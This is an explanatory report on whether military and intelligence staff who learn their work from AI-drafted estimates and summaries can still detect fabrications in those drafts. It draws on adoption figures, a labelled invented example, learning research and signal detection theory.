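# Whether military and intelligence staff who learn through AI drafts can still catch the drafts' errors

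## How staff learn to review, and what AI drafting changes

A military staff is the group of officers, sergeants and civilians who gather information for a commander and turn the commander's decisions into plans and orders. Much of the work is writing. Traditionally, junior staff have written first drafts, senior staff have corrected them, and the juniors have eventually become reviewers themselves. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now write many of those first drafts in the US armed forces. Their output sometimes includes made-up information. It is unclear whether people who learn the work from these drafts will know enough to notice errors when they become reviewers.

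### The documents and the people who check them

A staff estimate is a staff section's written assessment of the situation in its own field and what it means for the commander's options. The fields include intelligence, logistics, communications and fires (artillery and other long-range weapons). Before a river crossing, the logistics section might work out how many days of fuel the brigade has and which of two crossing sites its supply trucks can reach. *Staff Estimates Overview*, an older US Army course text, describes the purpose as finding the most effective solution that the available time allows, and the estimate ends by recommending feasible courses of action. A Small Wars Journal article, drawing on the Army's planning manual, lists the contents of the version that a section continuously updates: facts, assumptions, the state of friendly forces, enemy activities and capabilities,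 civil considerations, and conclusions with their risks. The conclusions matter most because they drive the commander's decisions. Marine Corps University teaches that staff estimates become the first drafts of their sections' parts of the operation plan, so a mistake in an estimate can end up in an order.

An intelligence summary is shorter and more regular. It condenses recent reporting on an adversary or an area and adds a judgement of what the reporting means. The United Nations (2026) trains its peacekeeping intelligence officers on a sample summary covering four days, with headings for highlights, threat actors, force protection, politics and upcoming events, and an assessment at the end. The form also has a line for the releasing officer, who is accountable for issuing it.

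The intelligence section of a US brigade typically divides the work the same way. A junior analyst or lieutenant drafts, a more experienced sergeant or captain corrects, and the head of the section approves. A reviewer is anyone who checks a draft before it goes to a commander or policymaker. When AI has written the draft, that includes the junior person whose name is on it.

Reviewers can apply the standards in the U.S. Army's *Intelligence Analysis* (2020), a manual written mainly for junior and mid-grade analysts. It requires analysts to keep reported information separate from their own assumptions and judgements, and to explain any change from earlier assessments. It also grades the rigour of analysis, from low, where analysts take information at face value and keep poor track of where it came from, to high, where they verify it systematically and look for independent sources that agree.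 Analysts do this work quickly, and a unit in heavy fighting may publish 15 or 20 one-page intelligence reports in a day, on top of its summaries.

By the customary account, staff learn to review by writing drafts and having them corrected. To write a summary unaided, a lieutenant has to read the raw reports, including the many that the summary will leave out, decide which ones matter, and commit to a judgement. A reviewer then strikes out a sentence and writes in the margin, "Which report shows this?" After enough rounds, the lieutenant knows roughly how the enemy's units behave and how reports about them tend to go wrong, and can ask the same question about someone else's draft. This account is plausible, but it does not establish how much of the learning comes from writing and how much from reading or from years in the job.

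An AI draft is a first version written by a language model for a person to check and sign. A junior who works from one reads the finished paragraph before the raw reports, if they read the reports at all. The senior now corrects the model's mistakes, which may not be the ones the junior would have made.

### Why drafts contain fabrications

A language model builds text a small piece at a time, choosing each piece because it is likely to follow what came before. This doesn't guarantee that the resulting sentence matches a report. Unit numbers, dates and map references follow regular patterns, so a model can easily produce one that has the right form but refers to nothing. Military formats make this more likely because they call for an entry under every heading.

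A fabrication is a statement in an AI draft that no source supports, such as an invented report, unit, date or citation. Three captains, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described several in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. They had used AI tools on the staff of a 101st Airborne Division brigade during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The tools produced incorrect unit designations and plausible names for control measures (the lines and areas that coordinate movement and fire on a map) that did not exist in the original order. They also made more ordinary errors, reversing phase lines and getting time and distance calculations wrong by 30 to 60 minutes, and they flagged no errors of either kind.

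The section chiefs caught these mistakes, and the captains credit training and discipline. But the captains could list only the errors that somebody noticed, and the section chiefs had presumably learned much of their trade before such tools existed. Their success is good evidence that experienced staff can catch fabrications, but much weaker evidence that their successors can.

### How far AI drafting has spread

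The US armed forces mainly get these tools through GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military personnel, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon added Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT on 31 August 2026.

AI use has grown fast by any count, though the counts disagree. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, put the number of AI users at 80,000 in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026). In September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil at all, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). Mazol thought about half a million used generative AI nearly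 every day, well below the 1.5 million daily users Michael had described in June. A day after Harper's report, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a weekly figure larger than Mazol's total. The officials were probably counting different things, so half a million regular users is the safer figure to reason from.

None of these figures is a count of drafts, but the reported uses suggest that some of the work is drafting. The Pentagon presented its version of ChatGPT as a tool for document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and officials have described using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

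The brigade at Fort Polk used its own tools for more of its staff work. Its lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while software transcribed him, and thirty minutes later the staff had a first draft of the brigade's order in the correct format. The staff also used AI to extract tasks and deadlines from the division's order and to draft warning orders, which tell subordinate units to start preparing. They finished three complete orders in roughly 23 hours each. They did not use AI to invent courses of action, reasoning that this takes tactical imagination and a feel for terrain and the enemy. This division of labour looks sensible for officers who already have those abilities, but a lieutenant may need to do the clerical work to develop them.

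The adoption figures are for GenAI.mil, which handles sensitive but unclassified material, while many intelligence summaries are classified. Mazol said that the department would also extend the most advanced models to its secret and top secret networks. For now, the figures show that a great many staff have an AI tool available when they write, but we can learn very little from them about who uses one to draft intelligence summaries.

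### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

Medical educators have the same worry about young doctors, and they have named three forms of it. Deskilling is the decline of a skill through lack of use. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during training. Mis-skilling is learning a machine's errors as if they were correct. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes mis-skilling slightly more broadly, as acquiring a flawed competence that passes for real learning. That paper is theoretical and about medical training, so it provides useful terms here but not evidence about soldiers.

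Deskilling is mostly a risk for people who already have the skill, such as a major who wrote summaries for ten years and has now stopped. A lieutenant whose first summary was an AI draft has little skill to lose. The lieutenant's risk is never-skilling, or not learning the skill in the first place, which is harder to see because there is no earlier, better performance to compare with. Detecting it requires an unaided test, which measures what people can do without the AI tool, and a comparison group who learned without one.

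Mis-skilling also affects beginners most. Suppose a model's drafts keep saying that a certain enemy regiment rests for a full day after every long march, and no report supports this. A major who has followed the regiment for years finds the claim odd, but a lieutenant knows too little to question it and remembers it as fact. Some years later, the lieutenant has become a reviewer, and approves every draft that repeats the false claim and queries the one correct draft that leaves it out, doing more harm than a reviewer who knew nothing about the regiment would.

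Rank is only a rough guide to who faces which risk. Tsim and colleagues argue that these failures depend on the particular person and the particular task, and the same applies to military and intelligence staff. For example, an experienced intelligence officer who moves to a planning job and first encounters logistics estimates as a model's drafts is a beginner at that task.

### A worked example

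The following summary is invented, as are the places and units in it.

> Enemy forces north of the river held their positions between 0600 on 3 May and 0600 on 4 May. Infantry dug new trenches west of Harrow Bridge, according to patrol report 17. Overnight the 41st Rocket Battalion moved from Dunmore to Kell Farm, 3 kilometres from the river, according to drone report 22. The move suggests that the enemy will attack across the river within 48 hours.

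The trenches are real, but the rocket battalion never moved. Drone report 22 covers a road junction far to the east and mentions no rockets. The model attached this real report's number to an invented event, and the forecast of an attack is based only on that event.

A reviewer can find one clue just by checking the source. Anyone who opens drone report 22 will see within a minute or two that it contains nothing about Kell Farm. A clerk with access to the report and the patience to look could do this without knowing anything about rocket artillery.

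The other clue is the position, 3 kilometres from the river. The 41st Battalion's rockets reach 70 kilometres, and in months of earlier reporting it has stayed at least 20 kilometres behind its own infantry. The battalion would gain nothing it needed by moving its launchers to Kell Farm, where artillery across the river could easily reach them. An analyst who has followed the battalion would question the position before opening any report, but it wouldn't stand out to someone who hasn't.

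Some of this knowledge is available in reference books. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) includes tables of march times for enemy forces and of the usual deployment of Soviet-style artillery. But a reviewer has to doubt something in the draft before looking it up, and a table of norms for a type of unit won't cover the habits of a particular battalion.

Knowledge on its own does not settle the matter either. An enemy about to attack may well do something out of character, and then the strange sentence is the most valuable one on the page. A good reviewer would not simply delete it. Knowing the battalion is a reason to open drone report 22 first, out of perhaps forty reports behind that day's summary, and the report then decides the question. (Even a reviewer who does know better may let the sentence pass, through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output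 over contrary evidence or one's own knowledge.)

Small changes to the example can greatly affect what it takes to catch the error. If the draft had moved the battalion between two villages 25 kilometres behind the infantry, nobody would find the move odd, and only the source check would expose the invention. In another version, drone report 22 does cover Kell Farm and records six covered trucks of unknown type, but the model has added the battalion's name. A reviewer checking the source in a hurry would find a genuine report of vehicles in the right place and accept the claim. To catch the error, a reviewer has to notice that the report never identifies the trucks and know enough about the battalion to doubt that they belong to it.

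### Four claims behind the worry

The fear that AI drafting will produce reviewers who cannot catch errors is fully justified only if four claims are all true.

1. AI drafting reduces what novices learn. It might not. Correcting a machine's draft could teach as much as writing one, and a junior could spend the hours saved on reading more of the raw reports.

2. The missing knowledge is what catches fabrications. In the summary above, opening one report was enough. If most fabrications are like that, a careful beginner will catch about as many as an expert.

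3. The gap lasts until the novices become reviewers. A lieutenant may be many years away from running a division's intelligence section, with schools, exercises and several postings in between, any of which might fill it. For a junior who signs AI drafts as their nominal author, on the other hand, reviewing starts in the first week.

4. No other check makes up for it. Software could compare every citation with its source, or a second section could read the draft. The U.S. Army's own scale of rigour gives some reason to want such checks whoever the reviewer is: it rates work as low in rigour when criticism comes mainly from supervisors, and as high when independent readers have gone through the reasoning as well.

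## Theories of whether one must produce work in order to judge it

Psychologists and sociologists were studying how people learn to judge work long before language models could write drafts. Some of their results suggest that a lieutenant who has never written a summary unaided will lack the knowledge to correct one. Others suggest that beginners learn more from studying finished work than from struggling to produce their own. Most of the experiments tested students on material such as word pairs and algebra, which is very different from the work of a brigade's intelligence section. The results are therefore more useful for understanding how staff there might learn than for estimating how much they learn.

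### Supervisors who no longer practise

The classic argument that supervisors need practice comes from industrial control rooms. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes plants where a computer runs the process while an operator watches, ready to take over or call for help. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, including emergencies, which take more skill to handle than normal running. But an operator who spends every shift watching gets less practice than one who runs the plant by hand.

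Bainbridge applied this to knowledge as well as to manual control. Operators learn how a plant responds by predicting what it will do, acting on the prediction and correcting it when they see the result. Bainbridge held that this knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and that people recall it efficiently only if they use it often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, because trainees without practical exercises have nothing to connect it to and soon forget it. The first operators of an automated plant may do well because they once ran it by hand. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated systems depended on those operators' skills, which nobody could expect later generations to have. The section chiefs who caught the AI tools' mistakes at Fort Polk were in much the same position as those first operators.

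Bainbridge argued that monitoring a complex process takes no less knowledge than running it. Someone who monitors a batch of chemicals has to know how its readings should change over time to recognize a wrong one. Making the operator keep a log doesn't ensure attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Staff might likewise sign a draft without noticing what it says.

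*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument with no experiment, and parts of it don't apply well to staff work. Much of it concerns operators who have minutes or seconds to stabilise a process, while a reviewer with an hour can look things up. Bainbridge also thought a person could not check a fast computer's decisions as it makes them, but a reviewer can at least open the reports behind a draft.

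Bainbridge's point about feedback applies better to staff work. A lieutenant who writes that the enemy will stay put, and learns the next morning that it has moved, has tested their own idea. One who only approved that forecast may learn less from the same news, but Bainbridge assumes this without demonstrating it. Studies of pilots, who also supervise automation, have since tested some of the argument. If Bainbridge was right, the remedy would take staffs fairly little time. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator where that would be impractical. An intelligence section could have its juniors write one summary a week without the tool.

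### Producing and remembering

Laboratory studies of memory also show a benefit from production, though a narrower one. Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, tested whether people remember a word better when they come up with it themselves. In their first experiment, 24 students went through 100 cards. Half read out pairs such as "rapid, fast". The others saw "rapid" and the letter f, knew that the missing word was a synonym, and had to produce "fast". The clues left so little choice that both groups said nearly the same words. On a later test, the students who had produced the words recognised more of them and were more confident in their answers. The result held for synonyms, opposites, rhymes and two other kinds of pair. The effect appeared again in a second experiment, whether or not students knew that a test was coming.

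Producing a word could aid memory because it takes more work than reading one. To find "fast", a student has to take in "rapid", search memory for words with a similar meaning and check each one against the letter f, steps that a reader can skip. Slamecka and Graf's third experiment, which used rhymes and a recognition test, suggests that the benefit doesn't come simply from paying closer attention to the card. Students who produced words remembered those words better than readers did, but they remembered the cue words no better, although closer attention should have helped with both. However, when Slamecka and Graf tested cued recall, in which people supply a word from a prompt, the advantage was not limited to the produced words. They considered several explanations for the effect and found difficulties with each.

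So a lieutenant who writes "the rocket battalion is staying well back" may remember that judgement better without remembering the drone reports behind it any better. The effect also has limits. In his notes on the *Generation effect*, Andy Matuschak, a researcher who designs learning tools, quotes a finding that people often recall a list they read just as well as a list they produced, and sometimes better, partly because producing the items disrupts memory for their order. This matters for intelligence staff, who often need to remember the order of events.

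Retrieval practice means recalling something from memory instead of rereading it. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) compared the two using short science passages. In their second experiment, one group of students read a passage during four study periods. Another group read it during one period and then took three tests, without feedback, in which they wrote down everything they could remember. The group that only read went through the passage about 14 times on average, and the tested group about 3 times. A week later, the tested group recalled 61% of the passage, compared with 40% for the group that only read.

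More exposure to the passage can't explain this, since the tested group had far less of it. Each test required students to recall the material without the page in front of them, as the final test did. But the tested group's advantage took time to appear, and five minutes after learning, the readers were ahead by 83% to 71%. When asked, the readers were also more confident that they would remember the passage well in a week. Instructors who tested their students on the last afternoon of a training course could therefore conclude that reading AI drafts works better than practice, and the students would probably agree.

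A lieutenant writing a summary normally has the reports open on the screen, so the task is not quite retrieval practice. Retrieval happens more when a commander asks an unexpected question in a briefing, or when a new report reminds an analyst of an old one. Both can still happen when an officer works from AI drafts. A senior could let the model write the summary, then close it and ask the junior to brief the enemy's positions from memory. If most of the learning comes from retrieval, AI drafting threatens it less than it first appears to, as long as someone asks such questions.

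### What beginners learn from finished work

Trying to produce the work may be a bad way for a complete beginner to learn it. In 1985, Sweller and Cooper reported five experiments on algebra, some of which replaced part of students' problem-solving with worked examples, meaning problems already solved step by step. Given the same study time, students who had studied examples later solved similar problems in about half the time and made about a fifth as many errors, according to Andy Matuschak's notes on *The Use of Worked Examples*. The gain disappeared when the structure of the test problems differed even modestly from that of the examples.

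Renkl (2023), in *Using Worked Examples for Ill-Structured Learning Content*, gives the usual explanation of why worked examples help beginners. A beginner who has just heard a rule barely understands it and can't reason from it to solve a problem. Searching for an answer fills working memory, so the beginner falls back on a shortcut, such as copying an earlier solution and changing the numbers. The shortcut may give the right answer, but it teaches nothing about the rule. A worked example removes the search, leaving the beginner free to think about why each step follows.

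A staff lieutenant who copies last week's summary and changes the dates is doing much the same thing. This weakens the usual view that staff learn by drafting. Some of their early drafts may have taught them very little until a senior's corrections turned the drafts into something like worked examples.

Intelligence work, unlike algebra, has no procedures that guarantee a correct answer. But Renkl lists studies that tried worked examples on other less orderly subjects, including legal analysis, medical diagnosis and essay writing, and argues that the same explanation applies. Two of Renkl's conditions matter for AI drafts. Learners have to explain the steps to themselves, which many don't do unless prompted, and they need to know something about the example's subject. A student learning to argue from a discussion of forest dieback also has to follow the forestry, and students who knew little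 about an example's subject learned little from it. A lieutenant who is new to both writing assessments and the enemy is therefore badly placed to learn how to write them from a draft about that enemy.

An AI draft is also usually a poor worked example. A good example is correct and shows how the solver got from problem to solution, whereas a draft may contain errors and doesn't show which reports were left out or why. A staff could reduce these problems by giving juniors checked summaries with the raw reports and asking them why each sentence is there. This would take a senior's time, though, and saving time is a large part of the appeal of AI drafting.

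Likourezos and Kalyuga describe the expertise-reversal effect, in which the advantage of worked examples over problem-solving disappears or reverses as learners gain knowledge. Renkl calls most lessons based on worked examples a starting point for complex skills, and wants learners to move on to problems once they understand the principles. The worked-example effect therefore supports postponing unaided writing but not abolishing it.

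### Learning from flawed work

Finding the errors in AI drafts may itself be good training. Große and Renkl (2007) tested a similar idea in probability, using erroneous examples, which are worked solutions with mistakes in them. *Do Novices and Advanced Students benefit from Erroneous Examples differently?* (Chen, Mitrovic and Mathews, 2016) reports that students in that study with more prior knowledge benefited when they had to apply what they had learned to quite different problems. Novices did significantly better when the researchers highlighted the errors, but advanced students gained nothing from the highlighting.

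This result weakens the hope that juniors will learn by catching fabrications, because nobody highlights the fabrications in a live draft. A junior who misses one learns nothing about detecting errors and may remember the false claim (mis-skilling).

Chen and colleagues' own experiment is more encouraging. They taught students to write database queries, giving some of them faulty queries to repair among the usual exercises. Novices who repaired faulty queries raised their scores on correcting errors from 39% to 88%, while those who saw only correct examples went from 42% to 57%, which was not a statistically significant change. But each group had only six novices, and 38 of the 64 people who started the study did not finish. The teaching software also told students whether each repair was right. With such feedback, practice at finding errors probably does make novices better at finding them.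 Staff who check AI drafts seldom get this feedback, since they hear nothing about most of the errors they miss.

Studying erroneous examples has a small average benefit. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) pooled 42 papers and found an average gain of 0.136 standard deviations over studying correct examples or solving problems. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Explaining the errors, or prompting learners to explain them, increased the gain.

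*Deliberate Erring Improves Far Transfer of Learning More Than Errorless Elaboration* (Wong, 2023) reports an experiment that directly compared making and correcting one's own errors with correcting other people's. Undergraduates studied science texts using two methods. In one, they deliberately wrote wrong versions of the text's ideas and then corrected them. In the other, they wrote correct versions and also spotted and corrected their peers' errors. They then had to apply the ideas in a distant field, such as using what they had learned about vaccines in forest management. They did better with material they had studied by making and correcting their own errors, but failed to recognise this even after the test.

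Wong's result is the best evidence here that reviewing teaches less than producing, since the reviewers saw the same errors and corrections as the producers. But Wong measured how well students could apply ideas, and someone who applies an idea badly may still recognise a false statement of it. The errors were also deliberate, while lieutenants' errors are usually accidental.

### Judging a field without practising it

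Some people judge work that they have never been able to do. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call their ability interactional expertise. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* defines it as the ability to converse expertly about a practical skill without being able to practise it, learned by talking with practitioners. Collins is the standard example. He spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves and learned to discuss their work well enough to pass for one of them, although, as a review in American Scientist points out, he could neither run the experiments nor do the mathematics. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, argue that scientists rely on this ability in peer review and on review committees. If so, a reviewer can be useful without having produced the kind of work under review.

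Collins and Evans tested the idea with an imitation game, in which a judge puts open-ended questions to a practitioner and to someone with only interactional expertise, then tries to tell which is which. In the best-known version, which Collins describes in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from people who see colours normally. Collins and Evans attributed this to the fact that the colour-blind people had spent their lives immersed in the talk of people who see colour.

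The game measures whether someone sounds like an expert, which language models do well even while inventing things. It doesn't measure whether someone would notice a false claim, although the two abilities surely overlap. A scientific peer reviewer has also usually done experiments, even if not the kind in the paper. Some critics of Collins and Evans go further and argue that all deep understanding depends on practice.

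Interactional expertise also takes a great deal of conversation. Collins and Evans rank kinds of knowledge. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on their book, places knowledge from a field's own literature below interactional expertise, because someone who only reads may not learn what the field considers important. A lieutenant who learns only from drafts reaches that lower level at best, and possibly not even that, since a machine wrote the drafts. A lieutenant who also sits in an operations room every day while a major and two sergeants argue about the rocket battalion may do much better, even if AI writes the summary. On this theory, those arguments need protecting, and AI drafting would do harm if it saved so much time that juniors and seniors stopped talking about the drafts.

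### Knowledge, suspicion and the cost of queries

A reviewer who knows little cannot make up for it by being suspicious. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out faint signals from noise, predicts that a more suspicious reviewer with the same knowledge will catch more errors but also flag more correct statements as wrong.

Suppose every claim in a draft arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Fabrications arouse more on average than sound claims do, but the two overlap, since some fabrications look ordinary and some sound claims look odd. Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It is high for a reviewer who knows the enemy well and zero for one who can't tell fabrications from sound claims. The threshold is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer queries a claim.

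If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of claim, and t is the threshold's distance above the average sound claim, then:

- share of fabrications caught = Φ(d′ − t)
- share of sound claims queried = Φ(−t)

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A neutral threshold lies halfway between the two averages, so for a reviewer with a d′ of 2 it is at t = 1. If a draft has 100 claims, 5 of them fabricated, this reviewer catches 84% of the fabrications, which is Φ(1), and queries about 15 of the 95 sound claims, since Φ(−1) is 16%.

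A reviewer with a d′ of 1 can also catch 84% of the errors, but only by lowering the threshold to t = 0, the level of suspicion that an average sound claim arouses. Half of the sound claims lie above that level, so the reviewer queries roughly 48 of them.

| Reviewer | Threshold (t) | Fabrications caught, of 5 | Sound claims queried, of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2, neutral threshold | 1 | 4.2 (84%) | 15 |
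| d′ = 1, neutral threshold | 0.5 | 3.5 (69%) | 29 |
| d′ = 1, catching as many fabrications as the first reviewer | 0 | 4.2 (84%) | 48 |
| d′ = 1, querying as few sound claims as the first reviewer | 1 | 2.5 (50%) | 15 |

If each query takes two minutes to settle, the reviewer with a d′ of 2 spends a little under 40 minutes on the draft. The less knowledgeable reviewer needs about 105 minutes to catch the same number of fabrications. With only 40 minutes, that reviewer would catch about half of them.

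Telling people to be sceptical lowers their threshold for querying a claim. They catch more fabrications but also query more sound claims, and the warning by itself makes them no better at telling the two apart. It can help them do so if it prompts them to open the sources, which give them new information. In the extreme case, a reviewer who spent 200 minutes checking all 100 claims would need very little knowledge of the enemy, as long as checking the sources could expose every fabrication.

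Staff work breaks some of the model's assumptions. The model treats suspicion as a single scale with two equally wide bell curves, and it treats claims as independent. But in the earlier example of the rocket battalion, the forecast of an attack depended on the invented move, so a reviewer who caught one would have caught both. The model also assumes that a query always settles whether a claim is sound, which fails when a genuine report shows six trucks of unknown type and the draft names the unit. The d′ values of 1 and 2 are illustrative and were not measured in any staff. Because d′ depends on the draft as well as the reviewer, it would fall for every reviewer if a better AI wrote fabrications that looked more like sound claims.

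### When fabrications are rare

The reviewer's threshold, treated as fixed so far, rises in practice when errors are rare, which is the wrong direction for catching them. People who search images for a target miss it more often when targets seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity typically reduces false alarms as well as correct detections. This suggests that searchers raise their threshold for reporting a target. They also seem to give up sooner when they haven't found anything.

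People can miss far more items when those items are rare. In a baggage-screening game, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these very rare items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The study itself, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection closely tracked the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

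Reading a summary is different from searching an X-ray image, and the size of the effect may not carry over, but the signal detection model gives a reason to expect a similar effect. If a reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and a missed fabrication and a needless query count as one mistake each, the best threshold depends on the reviewer's d′. With 5 fabrications in 100 claims, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 should set the threshold at about 2.5, which catches only one or two of the fabrications and queries almost nothing else. A reviewer with a d′ of 1 should approve almost everything, because that results in about five mistakes, and any serious attempt to find the fabrications would result in more.

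A missed fabrication that ends up in an order can do far more harm than two wasted minutes. For this draft, the neutral threshold is best when a miss is exactly 19 times as harmful as a needless query. But a junior hears about needless queries immediately from whoever has to answer them, and may never hear about a miss. This would tend to raise the threshold, most of all for juniors with the least knowledge.

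Better language models could make reviewers worse at catching fabrications. If fabrications fall from 5 in 100 claims to 1 in 1,000, far fewer will reach the commander, but reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of those that remain, and juniors will see too few to learn what one looks like. Bainbridge similarly argued that the most reliable automated systems in factories may need the greatest investment in training, because operators so rarely have to intervene. Seniors could plant known fabrications in drafts and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. In the laboratory, planted targets with feedback have reduced the tendency to miss rare targets (the low-prevalence effect), although the benefit depended on how often the planted targets were of the same kind as the real ones.

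### What each case predicts

An experiment could distinguish between the two cases. Two groups of new lieutenants would spend the same hours studying the same enemy, one writing summaries and the other working from AI drafts. Both would then review a draft with planted fabrications. If production is necessary, the lieutenants who wrote will have a higher d′. Their lead should be largest on claims like the rocket battalion's move to Kell Farm, which look wrong only to someone who knows the unit's habits, and smallest on citations that anyone can check. Warning the other group about fabrications should lead it to catch more of them but also to query more sound claims, leaving its d′ about the same.

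If studying finished work is enough, the second group should do at least as well in the first months, provided that its drafts are sound and the lieutenants must explain them. If the drafts contain unmarked errors and the lieutenants don't have to explain them, both theories predict that the group will do worse.

The test has to come at least several days after the training, because rereading can appear more effective than practice if people are tested within minutes. It also has to count the sound claims that reviewers query as well as the fabrications they catch. Otherwise, reviewers who are merely suspicious could appear knowledgeable. Experiments that give people an AI assistant and later take it away meet some of these requirements.

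The theories differ most over people further along in their training. One example is a captain who has worked for three years from well-explained AI drafts, among experienced colleagues who talk about the enemy all day, but has never written a summary alone. Bainbridge's argument implies that this captain will miss errors that an earlier generation caught. Research on worked examples suggests something similar for a different reason, which is that the captain should have moved on to unaided work long before. Collins and Evans, by contrast, would expect the captain to review drafts quite well.

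## Experiments that take the AI away after learning

Since 2023, researchers have run experiments on school pupils, programmers and volunteers recruited online. One group practises with AI, another practises without it, and both then take the same unaided test. Most experiments lasted between ten minutes and a few hours and used tasks with clear right answers, such as adding fractions. They are good at isolating what a learner loses when a machine does the work, but much less useful for predicting how a lieutenant will review drafts in ten years.

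Several of these experiments use Cohen's d to measure the size of an effect. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. With a d of 0.5, the average person in the weaker group would score at about the 31st percentile of the stronger group. Cohen's d is different from the d′ of signal detection theory.

### Practising with a chatbot that gives answers

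Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested nearly a thousand mathematics students at a high school in Turkey. The students, from about fifty classrooms in three year groups, took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Each session reviewed material already covered in the course. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, explains that students first worked on practice problems with their notes and textbook, then sat an exam without any resources. During practice, one group had no AI. Another had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would answer anything. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same underlying model but gave hints instead of answers.

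In the practice phase, students using GPT Base got grades 48% higher than students without AI, and students using GPT Tutor got grades 127% higher. In the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base got grades 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. This is a relative difference, so if the students without AI averaged 60 points, the GPT Base group would average about 50. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students who had practised with GPT Tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

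The GPT Tutor group more than doubled its practice grades but did not do noticeably better in the exam, so work done with the tool was a very poor guide to what students had learned. A senior who judges juniors by the summaries they produce with AI could likewise misjudge what they have learned, and asking the juniors how much they have learned may not help. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work, reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, overestimated their learning.

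A chatbot may also make people less willing to try. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with American adults. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right. The second experiment repeated this with more people and a better design, and the third used reading-comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance test.

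| Experiment | People analysed | Test problems solved, AI group | Solved, no AI | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The AI group solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments (d = 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42). It also skipped more, although the difference in the second experiment could easily be due to chance. For fractions, the second experiment gives the more reliable estimate. In the first, the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. This removed weak participants from the control group but left many in the AI group, because the chatbot could solve the problems for them. The researchers fixed this in the second experiment with a short test before the practice, and the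 gap was then 6 percentage points instead of 17.

These adults had learned fractions years earlier and almost certainly didn't forget them in 15 minutes. The AI group had done less practice that day, which would slow anyone down, but it also skipped more problems. In the first experiment, the extra skipping could account for up to 9 of the 17 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people have watched a machine solve problems in seconds, doing the same work by hand feels like more effort.

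Loss of persistence would matter for reviewers even if it had no effect on their knowledge, because checking a source such as drone report 22 takes patience, particularly when it is the fortieth of the day. However, the participants had little reason to care about their answers, and a lieutenant whose name is on the summary has more. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect could have worn off within hours.

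In the second experiment, test scores varied with how people said they had used the chatbot. The 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, nearly the same as the control group's 77%. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used the AI, solved 89%. They had practised without AI, just like the control group, yet did much better, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start. The people who asked for answers may similarly have been weaker from the start, which could explain some of their lower score. However, the short test before the practice found no significant difference between any of these groups.

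Working with fractions is very different from writing an intelligence summary, which requires reading many reports and deciding what they show as a whole. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes two experiments that are more similar to that task. Stadler and colleagues (2024) had students research a question. Those who used ChatGPT reported about 35% less of the mental effort that builds understanding than those who used a web search, and they produced worse work. Melumad and Yun (2025) found that people who learned about a topic from a language model's summaries ended up with shallower knowledge than people who searched the web, because the model had already put the material together. A lieutenant who reads an AI draft instead of the raw reports also skips the step of putting the material together.

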